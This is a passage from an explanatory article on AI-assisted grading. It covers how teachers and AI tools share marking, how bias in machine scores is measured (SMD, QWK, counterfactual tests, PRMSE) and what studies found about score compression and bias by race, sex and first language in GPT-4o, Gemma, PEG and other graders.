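# Bias and power disparities in AI-teacher collaboration on grading and assessment

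## How do teachers and AI systems share the work of grading?

AI-assisted grading is the use of software to suggest or assign marks, comments or labels for student work, usually with a teacher responsible for the result. Its oldest form, automated essay scoring, dates from the 1960s. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, teachers have also been able to get scores and comments through a web browser from a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text after training on very large amounts of it. AI-assisted grading raises an old question about whether marking treats groups of students alike, and a newer one about who controls a grade that a teacher and a program produced together.

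In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an English teacher has five classes of 30 students and 150 essays to mark. At ten minutes each, that would take 25 hours. She uploads the essays to a tool her school pays for, along with her rubric, a written guide to what work must show at each score level. Within minutes, the tool drafts a score out of six and a comment for every essay. She skims the drafts, changes a few and releases them all. One student opens the school's website and finds a 3 and four sentences of advice. He can't tell whether she read his essay, or whether the 3 was her mark or the tool's.

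Four parties contributed to that score of 3. The student wrote the essay and is affected by the result. The teacher approved the mark under her own name. The school chose the tool and sets the rules for using it, as an exam body does in public examinations. The vendor built the tool and can often change how it scores without asking the other three.

### What the tools do

Ellis Page, a former English teacher, built Project Essay Grade in the mid-1960s. His program counted things a computer of the time could count, such as the length of an essay, the length of its words and the number of commas. Page then took a sample of essays that people had already marked and used regression to find the weights that best reproduced their marks:

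predicted score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Each x is a count and each b is its weight. To score a new essay, the program takes the counts and applies the formula. Page treated the counts, such as the number of commas, as stand-ins for qualities he could not measure. The Educational Testing Service, a US testing organisation, began using its own engine, e-rater, in 1999. Its features were closer to what a marker looks for, and included grammatical errors, organisation and vocabulary.

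Later developers stopped choosing the features by hand. They give a neural network thousands of essays that trained raters have scored. The network turns the words into numbers and predicts a score, and the training procedure repeatedly adjusts the network's internal weights to bring its predictions closer to the raters' scores. The resulting system can match raters closely, but it is much harder to tell which qualities of an essay raise its score. Both kinds of system are built to reproduce human scores, including any unfairness in them.

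A teacher can give a general LLM a student's work and a rubric and ask for a score, without first training it on marked essays. Cukurova, Suraworachet and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Synergistic Teacher-AI Interactions with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, describe how such a model produces its answer. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), maps each token to a position in a mathematical space, computes how the tokens relate to one another, and then generates a reply one probable token at a time. The score is generated in the same way as the rest of the reply, so the same essay can get a 4 out of 6 on one attempt and a 3 on another.

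Other assistants draft feedback, quizzes, rubrics or lesson plans and never give a score. In a favourable account of one British assessment tool, the Research Schools Network describes detailed reports for teachers and simplified versions for students. Tools that don't give scores can still affect them, because an AI-drafted rubric partly determines what earns marks even when a teacher marks every essay by hand. Trey Conatser, who runs the University of Kentucky's teaching centre and uses AI to help write rubrics, told Hall (2026), in *AI's Effect on Grading, Assessment, and Course Evaluation*, that such a rubric might put too much weight on grammar and polish and too little on content.

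### Who marks and who checks

The simplest arrangement is for the software to mark alone, as it does for many online practice exercises. In the invented case above, AI drafts and the teacher reviews. The teacher is formally in charge but may change little. Jason Gulya, an English professor at Berkeley College, told Hall that a marker who has seen an 89 cannot unsee it.

AI can also serve as a check on human graders. When the GMAT, a business-school admission test, began using e-rater, one human reader and the engine each scored the essay, and another human reader stepped in if the two scores differed by more than a point. Hall describes a similar, recent design at New York University, where Panagiotis Ipeirotis had an AI voice agent examine 36 students orally. He, a teaching assistant and three LLMs then graded the transcripts. People and models mostly agreed, and Ipeirotis judged the models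 stricter and more consistent. This is one instructor's account of one small class, in a course about AI, but the design lets graders spot disagreements before anyone issues a grade.

The most cautious way to use AI in grading is to have it comment on student work without assigning marks. Instructors at the University of California, Davis have students collect feedback from classmates and an AI tool, and reflect on both while they revise. Students found the AI comments helpful when they received them alongside a classmate's.

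Cukurova and colleagues divide these arrangements more finely into five levels of what they call teacher-AI teaming, based on the information, decisions and actions that pass between teacher and tool. They also reviewed 103 studies, published between 2010 and 2025, of teacher-facing AI, meaning tools whose output goes to a teacher who decides what to do with it. The shares below cover the 39% of those studies that used generative AI, and the grading examples are illustrations.

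| Level | What passes between teacher and tool | An example in grading | Share of studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | A request and a result | The teacher pastes in an essay and asks for a score | 14% |
| Situational | The tool supplies information and the teacher acts on it | A summary of which students misread the question | 23% |
| Operational | The teacher sets goals or parameters and the tool works to them | The teacher supplies a rubric and weightings for a whole class set | 67% |
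| Praxical | Each adjusts to the other over several rounds | The teacher corrects some draft marks and the tool applies the corrections to the rest | 2% |
| Synergistic | Either can challenge the other, with reasons | The tool disputes the teacher's mark and the two work towards an agreed one | None |

The generative-AI group has about 40 studies, so 2% is a single study. The percentages add up to more than 100%, presumably because some studies count at two levels. The reviewers focused on interaction and left out tools that do a whole job unaided. They think plain requests probably dominate everyday use, regardless of what researchers prefer to study.

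Some evidence suggests that collaboration at the praxical level improves grading. Cukurova and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Liu in which grading assignments with AI took teachers 44% less time and was 6% more accurate than grading by hand. The bottom row is probably empty because developers tune LLMs towards answers that people like, which may weaken the models' tendency to disagree. Combining a person and a machine also does not guarantee a better result. In a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro of more than a hundred experiments, most of them outside education, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone in 58% of cases.

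The five levels don't show who decides the final grade, which matters in grading. A teacher at the operational level might override every mark she dislikes, or none, and the level would be the same. An older scheme by Molenaar ranks arrangements by how much control passes from teacher to machine. Cukurova and colleagues think it focuses too much on dividing up tasks and too little on what the teacher learns. That is a fair criticism for teaching in general, but anyone asking who controls a grade also needs Molenaar's scale.

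### What depends on the mark

The stakes of a mark depend on what it affects. A comment on a draft has low stakes because a student can ignore bad advice or ask the teacher about it. The stakes are high when a grade decides entry to a course, a class or a university. Teachers call feedback on work in progress formative assessment, and judgements at the end of a unit or year summative assessment.

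Schools often use the same mark both formatively and summatively. The Department for Education's *School and college voice* (2026) surveyed school staff in England in December 2025 and asked secondary leaders how they used summative results for pupils aged roughly 11 to 14. Among leaders whose schools ran such assessments, 87% used the results to help sort pupils into sets or streams by attainment, 88% reported them to parents and 72% counted them towards end-of-year grades. Teachers of English and maths also used these assessments formatively, 93% of them to find gaps in what pupils understood. So when a teacher takes a score from an AI tool to save time, that score can help determine which maths class a pupil joins, even if nobody chose to let software place pupils.

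### How many teachers grade with AI

Most teachers in the United States and Britain now use AI for something. Brenan (2026), in *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*, reports that 59% of US school educators had used it over the previous year. Langreo (2026), in *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next*, reports that US use held steady over the year to November 2026. In the English survey of December 2025, 82% of primary and 78% of secondary teachers had used generative AI in their jobs.

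Grading accounts for a much smaller part of this use. Among those English users, 8% in primary schools and 34% in secondary schools used AI for "assessments, plagiarism checks, marking and feedback", or about a quarter of all secondary teachers. In a YouGov poll of 1,033 UK teachers in June 2026, eight in ten used AI but only 8% of those users marked or graded with it, or roughly one teacher in fifteen (Kenney, *AI use ‘cuts teacher workload but not hours worked’, study suggests*). The wording probably explains much of the gap, because the government's category includes plagiarism checks and YouGov's does not. Wespieser's *From novelty to normal* gives 46% for marking among English users in late 2025, which is hard to reconcile with either survey or with her own conclusion that most use lies outside marking.

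Teachers' use of AI for grading varies widely between countries. In TALIS, the OECD's survey of teachers, about a third used AI in 2024 and a quarter of those used it to assess or mark, or about one teacher in twelve overall. Among teachers who used AI, the share who assessed or marked with it was at least half in South Africa, Türkiye, Viet Nam and several other countries, and 85% in Uzbekistan. These figures are two years old, and the OECD expects that overall AI use has risen since.

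University teachers seem just as hesitant to use AI for grading. Hall reports that 11% of US faculty use it to grade to some extent, a figure from Watson and Rainie's *The AI Challenge* (2026), which surveyed 1,057 faculty in October and November 2025. The sample was not scientific, and respondents leaned clearly towards calling AI grading of student essays illegitimate. In Latin America, 19% of faculty use AI for feedback on assignments, while 50% of students support the idea, according to the Digital Education Council's *92% of Students and 79% of Faculty Actively Engaging with AI* (2026). Hall expects AI grading to become more common as the course software universities already use adds AI marking features. This forecast is plausible, although a vendor of assessment software paid for Hall's report.

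Teachers turn to AI because of their workload. Across OECD countries, 40% of teachers say that too much marking causes them stress. It is less clear how much time AI saves. In an April 2025 Gallup poll covered by Fortune (2025), weekly users estimated that AI saved them about six hours a week. A year later, in an NPR/Ipsos poll of 545 US teachers, most of those who used AI for work said that it saved them time, but 63% put the saving at two hours a week or less (Michigan Public, *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet*, 2026). The Gallup group used AI more often, which accounts for some of the difference, and all of these figures are teachers' own estimates. In the YouGov poll, 51% of users said that AI eased their workload, but only 35% worked fewer hours.

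Many teachers decide for themselves how to use AI in grading. Gallup surveyed 2,069 US public school teachers in February and March 2026, and Malek Ash and Senseman report in *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* that 58% had no written or spoken guidance on using AI for grading and feedback. Of those who had some, just over half said it neither encouraged nor discouraged AI use.

### Bias, random error and power disparity

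Complaints about AI grading tend to confuse three problems, and a remedy for one may not help with the others. Bias is error that consistently makes marks too low or too high for one group of students or one kind of work. Random error makes marks too high or too low without a pattern. Power disparity is an unequal ability to set, question or change a grade, or to escape its consequences.

Suppose that every essay in a year group deserves a 4 out of 6.

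- At one school the tool gives a 3 to every English language learner (a student whom a US school officially designates as still acquiring English) and a 4 to everyone else. The school shows students how the tool arrived at the score, and a teacher re-marks any essay on request. There is bias here, with no random error and little disparity of power.
- A second school has the same open rules, but its tool gives half the students a 3 and half a 5, by chance, in every group. The average is 4 for everybody. This is random error without bias, which is no comfort to a student who needed a 4.
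- The tool at a third school gives every essay the 4 it deserves. Students cannot see the rubric or ask for a re-mark, and the teacher cannot alter the score. Every grade is correct, and if the vendor's next update made them wrong, nobody in the building could put them right.

The three can also reinforce one another. Suppose that in the second school, where the tool is unbiased but erratic, students from confident families query every 3 and the rest query none. The teacher corrects the queried 3s to 4s, and nobody queries a 5. The confident group now averages 4.5 while the others still average 4, so the queries have created a half-mark gap that was not in the tool's grades.

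## How is bias in a machine-given grade measured?

In the three invented schools, every essay deserved a 4, so the wrong marks were easy to spot. Nobody knows what mark a real essay deserves, so researchers use the human score, the mark given by trained raters, and check whether the machine's mark differs from it more for some groups of students than for others.

### Four measures

The simplest measure is the raw gap, worked out separately for each group:

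gap = mean machine score − mean human score

A negative gap means the machine graded a group more harshly than people did. Suppose human raters give English language learners 3.5 on average and everyone else 4.0, while a tool gives the two groups 3.0 and 3.9. The gaps are −0.5 and −0.1. The subgroup difference, which points to bias, is the first gap minus the second, or −0.4. If the tool took half a point off everyone's grade, it would be harsh, but the subgroup difference would be zero.

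A gap of 0.4 is large on a six-point scale and trivial on a hundred-point one. The standardised mean difference (SMD) allows for this by dividing the gap by the spread of the marks:

SMD = (mean machine score − mean human score) / standard deviation

*Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, a 2023 memorandum from the Educational Testing Service (ETS) by Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, gives two possible divisors for the standardized mean difference (SMD): the standard deviation of the human scores, or a pooled standard deviation for the human and machine scores. If the standard deviation is one point, the language learners in the example have an SMD of −0.5. The memorandum also gives the limits in common use, which come from a 2012 framework by Williamson and others. The SMD should be smaller than 0.15 in either direction. Agreement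 between machine and human should be at least 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and less than 0.10 below the agreement between two human raters. These limits are conventions, and a score that meets them all can still be unfair to somebody.

Groups often differ in their average human score, and a machine may treat strong essays differently from weak ones whoever wrote them. To separate the two effects, researchers compare students to whom the raters gave the same score:

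conditional gap at score h = mean machine score for group A at h − mean machine score for group B at h

Suppose a tool scores essays that human raters all marked as 4, and averages 3.4 on those by language learners and 3.9 on those by other students. A difference between the groups' average human scores can't explain that gap. RSMTool, an open-source program from ETS, includes a version of this check. It uses regression to estimate the share of the variation in the machine's errors that group membership explains after controlling for the human score.

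Noise in human marks can distort this third measure. An essay that one rater marked 5 may be a true 5 or a 4 that the rater marked generously. These overmarked 4s make up a larger share of the 5s in a group that averages 3.3 than in a group that averages 4.3. Even a perfect machine would therefore give the lower-scoring group lower marks, on average, among essays that a human marked 5. A second human mark for each essay lets researchers estimate the noise and adjust for it.

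The fourth measure, the counterfactual test, needs no human score. It keeps the work the same and changes only a cue to who wrote it, such as a name or a label:

counterfactual difference = mean of [score with cue A − score with cue B], over the same essays

When two copies of an essay differ only in a cue to the student's identity, such as a name, a difference in grade can only come from the cue or from random variation in the model's output. The test is therefore very good evidence of bias triggered by the cue. It can't detect bias against the writing itself, such as marking down a turn of phrase that is common in one community, because the phrase appears in both copies. Removing names also doesn't guarantee that a model can't infer who is writing. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, a 2025 paper, tested whether GPT-4o could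 infer a student's gender and first language from the essay alone.

Under Williamson's framework, as *Automated Coding of Communication Data Using ChatGPT* (2025) describes it, testers should calculate the SMD and also check, for each group, how closely machine scores correlate with human scores, how reliable the machine scores are, and how well they predict a second human rating or some outside result. But *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) reports that testers typically run, or at least publish, only the SMD for each group. Independent researchers have also had little data to work with. *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring* (2024) identified only two public essay collections that record student demographics. The larger, PERSUADE 2.0, has more than 25,000 argumentative essays by US students in grades 6 to 12.

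### How high agreement can hide a gap

Studies of machine scoring mostly report agreement, and the usual statistic is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025) gives the general formula:

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ)

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of essays that the human scored i and the machine scored j, and Eᵢⱼ is the number that chance alone would produce. The weight wᵢⱼ grows with the square of the distance between i and j, so a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 studies in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* and found that agreement was generally moderate to good.

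Overall agreement with human marks is useful to know, but it shows very little about bias. For example, a tool might grade 1,000 students, 100 of whom are English language learners. In both groups the human marks run from 2 to 6, with a standard deviation of one point. The tool matches the human mark exactly for the other 900 students and gives every language learner one point too few. The overall results look excellent, with 90% exact agreement, a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of about 0.95 and a standardized mean difference (SMD) of −0.1, all inside the usual limits. For the language learners alone, the SMD is −1.0, nearly seven times the limit. The 900 accurate marks outweigh the 100 wrong ones in the overall figures, which would look even better if the group were smaller.

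### The ETS test of GPT-4o

In 2024 two ETS researchers looked for a gap of this kind in the scores given by GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model. The Hechinger Report, a US education news site, described their draft that June, and Johnson and Zhang's *Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays* (2024) followed as a journal article. The figures below are from the draft and describe a model that is now several generations old.

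The researchers had GPT-4o grade 13,121 essays from PERSUADE 2.0, written by students in grades 8 to 12 between 2015 and 2019. Expert raters had already scored the essays from 1 to 6. GPT-4o received the same scoring guide but no scored examples, and neither the raters nor the model had information about any student's race. The mean score was 3.7 from the human raters and 2.8 from the model. Even if the scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the gap would be a standardized mean difference (SMD) of −0.6, four times the usual limit of 0.15.

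The model's scores averaged about 0.9 points below the human scores for White, Black and Hispanic students, and about 1.1 points below for Asian American students, whose average fell from 4.3 to 3.2 but was still the highest of any group. The researchers considered the extra penalty modest but too large to ignore, and could not explain it. Swapping names would not have revealed the difference, because the model was given no names.

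One possible cause is central tendency bias, a marker's tendency to score towards the middle, under-marking strong work and over-marking weak work. GPT-4o hardly used the top of the scale, awarding three sixes where the raters awarded 732. In 1,221 cases, the raters gave a 5 and the model gave a 3. This kind of bias can lower scores more for a group with more top essays, whether or not the marker is biased against the group itself.

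The idea is testable. Under pure compression, the machine's score is a straight-line function of the human score with a slope b below 1:

machine score = a + b × human score

gap = a − (1 − b) × human score

If the machine compresses the range of scores, the gap between its mean and the human mean should become steadily more negative as a group's human mean rises. Across all the essays, the human mean was 3.7 and the gap was −0.9. For Asian American students, the human mean was 4.3 and the gap was −1.1. The machine's mean therefore rose about two-thirds as much as the human mean. That much compression is plausible, so on these two figures alone it could account for all of the extra penalty.

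The other groups don't fit as well. Their average human scores have to be estimated from a comment under The Hechinger Report's article, where a reader calculated that the model's average was 77% of the human average for white students and 73% for Black and Hispanic students. If the gap is 0.9 points in both cases, the human averages are roughly 3.9 for white students and 3.3 for Black and Hispanic students.

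| Group | Human mean | Reported gap | Gap expected from compression alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian American | 4.3 | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| White | about 3.9 | −0.9 | about −1.0 |
| Black and Hispanic | about 3.3 | −0.9 | about −0.8 |

The line was drawn through the first row, so only the other two rows test it. Compression should have lowered white students' scores by about 0.2 points more than Black and Hispanic students' scores, but the reported losses were the same. Compression may have been weak, in which case something else about Asian American students' essays lowered their marks. Or it may have been strong enough to explain their penalty, in which case Black and Hispanic students lost more than compression predicts, and the equal gaps of 0.9 hide this. The estimates are too rough to show which is right, because the discrepancies and the rounding are both about a tenth of a point. Comparing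 the groups at each human score, with an adjustment for noise in the human marks, would settle it.

### Compression in newer models

Models newer than GPT-4o still show central tendency bias. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a 2026 report from a project led by the Cambridge psychologist Deborah Talmi, tested Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 761 psychology essays by 125 volunteers at three British universities. Each essay already had a moderated mark out of 100. The researchers tried 27 prompts per model, combining three levels of rubric detail, three levels of information about the expected marks and three ways of reasoning towards a score. They used a fifth of the essays to choose the best prompt for each model, then combined the three models' marks, giving more weight to the more accurate ones.

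| University | Essays | Same degree class as the human mark | Average difference in marks | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

None of the three QWK scores reaches the 0.70 that testing organisations look for, though human markers of long essays often agree only moderately with each other. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* reports that the researchers suspect the range of grades explains the differences between universities. The range was narrowest at Cambridge, where students wrote every essay in an exam hall, and widest at Manchester Metropolitan, where all the essays were coursework. If most students are in the middle, a marker who gives everyone a middling mark will often get the class right. The range can't be the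 whole explanation, because a narrow range normally lowers QWK and Cambridge had the highest score.

When the researchers had the models re-mark 100 essays over five days, Gemini and Claude gave the identical mark at least 98% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 84% of the time. The models also agreed with one another more than with human markers. But all three bunched their marks toward the middle. On average, each model marked essays that humans gave 75 several points too low and essays that humans gave 50 several points too high. Machine and human marks matched, on average, in the upper 50s to low 60s. Some prompts explicitly told the models to avoid bunching, but it persisted even with the best prompts. Averaging the three models' marks didn't help because they all erred in the same direction.

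OpRaise also compared the spread of machine and human marks as a ratio, with 1.0 meaning an equal spread. The results ranged from 0.47 for Gemini at Cambridge to 0.82 for Claude at Nottingham. A ratio below 1.0 is not always a fault, because part of the spread in human marks is random error, which a perfect marker would not reproduce. According to Casabianca and colleagues, the spread of the true scores equals the spread of the human scores multiplied by the square root of the correlation between two human raters. If that correlation were 0.6, a perfect marker would have a ratio of 0.77. By that standard, Claude's 0.82 would be no cause for concern, but Gemini's 0.47 would still be much too low.

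The Cambridge-led study did not break its results down by race, sex or first language, so it cannot establish bias against any of those groups. It does show that any group with many students near the top of the range would lose marks on average, while any group with many near the bottom would gain them.

Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), a team based mainly at Cardiff University, found even stronger compression in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*. They had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant mark 50 first-year bioscience essays on seven criteria, under four prompting conditions. The human mean was 66.1. The AI mean was higher in seven of the eight combinations of model and condition, by up to 7.3 marks, although one of the seven differences was not statistically significant. In all eight, the AI marks had a narrower spread than the human marks. The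 team's statistical model predicted that an essay with a human mark of 50 would get about 66 from the AI, and one with a human mark of 80 would get about 67. Some of this compression is probably an artefact, because a single academic marked each essay and the team deliberately picked essays from across the range. An essay at the extreme of one person's marks is often there partly by luck, so a second human marker would also tend to mark it closer to the middle.

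### Harsh in one study, generous in another

GPT-4o lowered the average by almost a point in the ETS test but raised marks in most of the Cardiff conditions. The average gap depends heavily on how the researchers set up the task, so these results conflict less than they appear to.

The prompt alone can change whether a model marks too harshly or too generously. In the Cardiff study, GPT-5.1 Instant averaged 3.6 marks below the human mean when given only the rubric and the essay. With the same rubric, but marking the essays one after another in a single chat, it averaged 7.3 marks above the human mean. Kay and colleagues speculate that the model's marking drifted upwards as the chat went on, but they did not test this. Models that were shown some human marks were too generous by roughly two to five marks.

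Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, found a similar sensitivity in open-weight models. On a six-point scale, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored one set of US school essays 0.39 points too low when the prompt gave only the scale, and 0.05 too low when it gave the full rubric. On a set of essays by English language learners, which raters had marked trait by trait, the full rubric made the same model harsher, moving its error from −0.66 to −0.83. The error also varied with the trait being judged, and models were often much harsher than people on grammar and conventions.

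A machine can also seem biased for or against a class because it compresses marks into a narrower range than human markers use. Suppose it agrees with human markers on work they mark at 60, but gives lower marks than they do to better work and higher marks to weaker work. It will look harsh on a class with a human average of 70 and generous to a class with an average of 50, though it worked in the same way for both.

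An average error is fairly easy to correct. Kucia and colleagues propose having people mark a small sample, measuring the machine's average error against their marks, and adjusting its scores by that amount. But applying the same correction to every score leaves differences in error between subgroups unchanged. Adding 0.9 points to every essay in the ETS test would have brought white, Black and Hispanic students level with their human averages but left Asian American students about 0.2 points below theirs.

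### When the human marks are biased

The first three measures all take the human score as correct. The error that matters to a student has two parts:

machine score − deserved score = (machine score − human score) + (human score − deserved score)

Comparing machine scores with human scores reveals only the first part. Suppose raters under-mark one group by half a point. A tool that copies their scores perfectly will have a gap of zero, an SMD of zero and a QWK of 1, but it will under-mark the group by the same amount. A tool that gave the deserved marks would have a gap of +0.5 for that group, and the usual checks would flag it for favouritism.

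It is hard to tell from human scores alone whether they are biased. The Learning Agency's *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* describes human scores that differed between racial groups even though the raters had received anti-bias training. The raters may still have been biased, or the scores may have reflected real inequities in what US schools had given Black students. The analysts could not separate these explanations, so they asked only whether ChatGPT would treat the groups differently than the raters had.

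More human marks solve part of the problem. Fox, Samra and Jung (2026), in *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, assembled 32,534 responses to mock GCSEs, the exams that British pupils take at about 16, each with two human marks. With two marks, researchers can see how far examiners disagree among themselves before they blame a machine for disagreeing with one of them. They can also estimate how well the machine predicts the average mark that many raters would give, which is the purpose of the statistic in the ETS memorandum's title:

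PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared error in predicting the true score) / (variance of the true score)

A PRMSE of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means prediction no better than giving every essay the average mark. PRMSE can reveal weaknesses that the standard checks miss. Casabianca and colleagues found one test question with a QWK of 0.86 and an SMD of 0.01, both comfortably acceptable, but a PRMSE of only 0.25.

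The "true score" in that formula is still an average of human opinion. Averaging cancels errors that differ between raters but keeps any prejudice they share. The counterfactual test avoids this problem because it uses no benchmark. Researchers can run it on both people and machines by giving them the same essay under different names.

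## Which students do automated graders mark differently, and why?

A grader that never sees a student's name can still mark some groups too low or too high, because students from different backgrounds tend to write differently. ETS researchers found such differences long before anyone graded with LLMs. In *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2012) compared the automated grader e-rater with human raters on the GRE, a graduate admissions test, and the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The Hechinger Report notes that e-rater tended to inflate the TOEFL scores of students from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong. *An Annotated Bibliography of Writing Assessment* (Haswell, Donnelly and colleagues, 2012) summarises the likely cause, which is that for certain groups, e-rater gave higher marks than people did to essays that were well organised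 and developed but weak in grammar and usage. Bridgeman and colleagues thought the differences were generally modest but too large to ignore.

In *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, Kwako and Ormerod (2024) looked for similar gaps in XLNet, a neural network they trained on about 12,400 PERSUADE essays and tested on about 10,400 others. Among students with the same human score, XLNet scored girls 0.06 standard deviations higher than boys and Black students 0.07 lower than White students. It scored English language learners and students from poorer families about 0.10 lower than their classmates, but those differences were not statistically significant. Human raters had also scored girls above boys and White students above Black students, so XLNet slightly widened those gaps.

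Even these small gaps may overstate the bias. Two human raters agreed on the essays with a QWK of only 0.745, so noise in the human marks probably accounts for part of the gaps. If Black and White students' average human scores were half a standard deviation apart, noise alone would produce a gap of about 0.07.

### English language learners

*Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (Huang and Wilson, 2025) compared the current version of Project Essay Grade (PEG) with three LLMs on 541 essays by third and fourth graders in one US school district. About a third of the third graders and nearly half of the fourth graders were English language learners. Professional raters had scored each essay on six traits, for a total between 6 and 30. PEG now combines more than 800 language features with neural networks. The LLMs received the rubric, five scored example essays, and instructions to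 act as an experienced rater of essays by students that age.

| Grader | QWK, all students | QWK, English language learners | QWK, other students |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEG | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

All four graders agreed with the human rater less often on language learners' essays than on other students' essays. The gap was widest for PEG, whose average error was 0.69 points larger for language learners. The LLMs' errors were about the same size for both groups.

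The results changed when Huang and Wilson controlled for the human score. Being a language learner then explained an extra 0.9% to 1.6% of the variation in the LLMs' errors, which was statistically significant, and 0.6% of the variation in PEG's, which was not. The difference between 0.6% and 0.9% is small, so this is weak evidence that the LLMs are subtly biased and PEG is fair. The figures also don't show whether language learners' marks were too low or too high.

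PEG had an advantage in this comparison because its developers had trained it on earlier essays from the same grades and similar tasks, while the LLMs had only five examples. Huang works for Measurement Incorporated, the company that makes PEG, though the results on language learners are not favorable to PEG.

### Race, family income and sex

The Learning Agency ran a larger test, in which GPT-4o scored about 5,200 argumentative essays from ASAP 2.0, a collection of work by US students in grades 6 to 12. The prompt gave one example essay for each score from 1 to 6 and the percentage of essays that human raters had given that score. The differences between groups in GPT-4o's scores, in standard deviations, were:

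- 0.71 between Asian or Pacific Islander students and Black students
- 0.38 between economically disadvantaged students and others
- 0.34 between English language learners and others
- 0.08 between girls and boys

The analysts had set a threshold of 0.5, so they treated only the first figure as large enough to matter. But all four figures combine any bias with real differences in the essays. GPT-4o's average scores differed only slightly or negligibly from the human averages for every group. The gap between Asian and Black students in GPT-4o's scores largely also appeared in the human scores.

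In the Learning Agency's test, GPT-4o's average score for Asian and Pacific Islander students did not differ significantly from the human average, but in the ETS test of the same model, Asian American students lost about 0.2 points more than other groups. The prompts probably explain much of the discrepancy, since the ETS researchers gave the model no scored examples and no information about how often each score occurs. The two tests also used essays from different collections.

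GPT-4o still bunched its marks when given the examples. It gave mostly 3s and 4s and no 6s, even though, according to its prompt, 0.61% of essays had earned a 6, which would be about 30 of the 5,200. If two students in a large group wrote essays worth a 6 and received a 4, the group's average would barely change, but both students would lose a mark that could have got them into an advanced class.

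### First language

*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) gives the most detailed results on first language. Gayed fine-tuned Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, on 480 scored TOEFL essays and had it score 12,100 others from 2006 and 2007, with 1,100 by native speakers of each of 11 languages. Human raters had originally scored the essays from 1 to 5, but the public collection gives only three bands: low (1 to 2), medium (2.5 to 3.5) and high (4 to 5).

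Within each band, Gemma gave higher scores to writers from four European language groups (German, French, Spanish and Italian) than to writers from three East Asian ones (Chinese, Japanese and Korean). The gap was 0.33 points among medium-band essays, 0.30 among high-band essays and 0.21 among low-band essays. That is enough to change a result near a boundary. Of the essays that human raters placed in the high band, Gemma rated 48% of those by Japanese speakers as medium, compared with 14% of those by German speakers.

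The middle column below shows how many standard deviations Gemma's scores for each language were from the average for essays in the same band.

| First language | Gemma's scores relative to the band average | Share of essays that human raters placed in the high band |
|---|---|---|
| German | +0.55 | 61% |
| French | +0.32 | 42% |
| Hindi | +0.29 | 58% |
| Spanish | +0.11 | 42% |
| Turkish | −0.01 | 36% |
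| Italian | −0.01 | 28% |
| Telugu | −0.10 | 32% |
| Chinese | −0.23 | 25% |
| Arabic | −0.24 | 18% |
| Japanese | −0.34 | 17% |
| Korean | −0.34 | 23% |

Gayed offers two explanations and says the data can't fully separate them. One is that Gemma may be biased by habits of sentence structure or organisation that writers carry over from their first language and that the rubric doesn't cover. The other is that the bands are too coarse. If German speakers' high-band essays were mostly 5s and Japanese speakers' were mostly 4s, a fair marker would also score the German speakers higher within the band.

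The table supports the second explanation more strongly than Gayed's discussion does. Its two columns put the languages in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of about 0.96. Coarse bands would produce this pattern, because a group with many high-band essays will usually also have more essays near the top of each band. Prejudice against East Asian phrasing would not obviously explain why Hindi, Turkish, Telugu and Arabic also fall in order of their human scores.

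But the coarse bands probably don't explain all of Gemma's gaps. A rough calculation from the band shares, assuming each group's scores follow a bell curve, suggests that the European and East Asian essays really differ by about 0.1 points within the medium band and 0.2 within the high band. Gemma's gaps were 0.33 and 0.30. Noise in the human marks would account for part of the remainder, so the remaining bias may be real but is smaller than the reported gaps. ETS could settle the question by releasing the original half-point scores.

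Results for first language differ between studies. Gemma gave Chinese and Korean speakers low marks, the reverse of what e-rater did in 2012. Gayed describes a 2025 study by Liu, Qi and Lu in which a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 was too generous to Chinese, French, German and Spanish speakers, and most generous to German speakers. A 2023 study of GPT-4 by Yancey and others found no significant differences by first language or gender. There is no general rule that machines mark East Asian students up or down, so a school has to test its own tool to find out how it marks them.

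### Unbalanced training data

A common explanation for such gaps is that a scorer trained mostly on one group's writing misjudges everyone else's. In *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this by changing the mix of students in the training data. They used BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018, and short written answers to 21 questions from California's eighth-grade science test. Each answer earned 0, 1 or 2 points.

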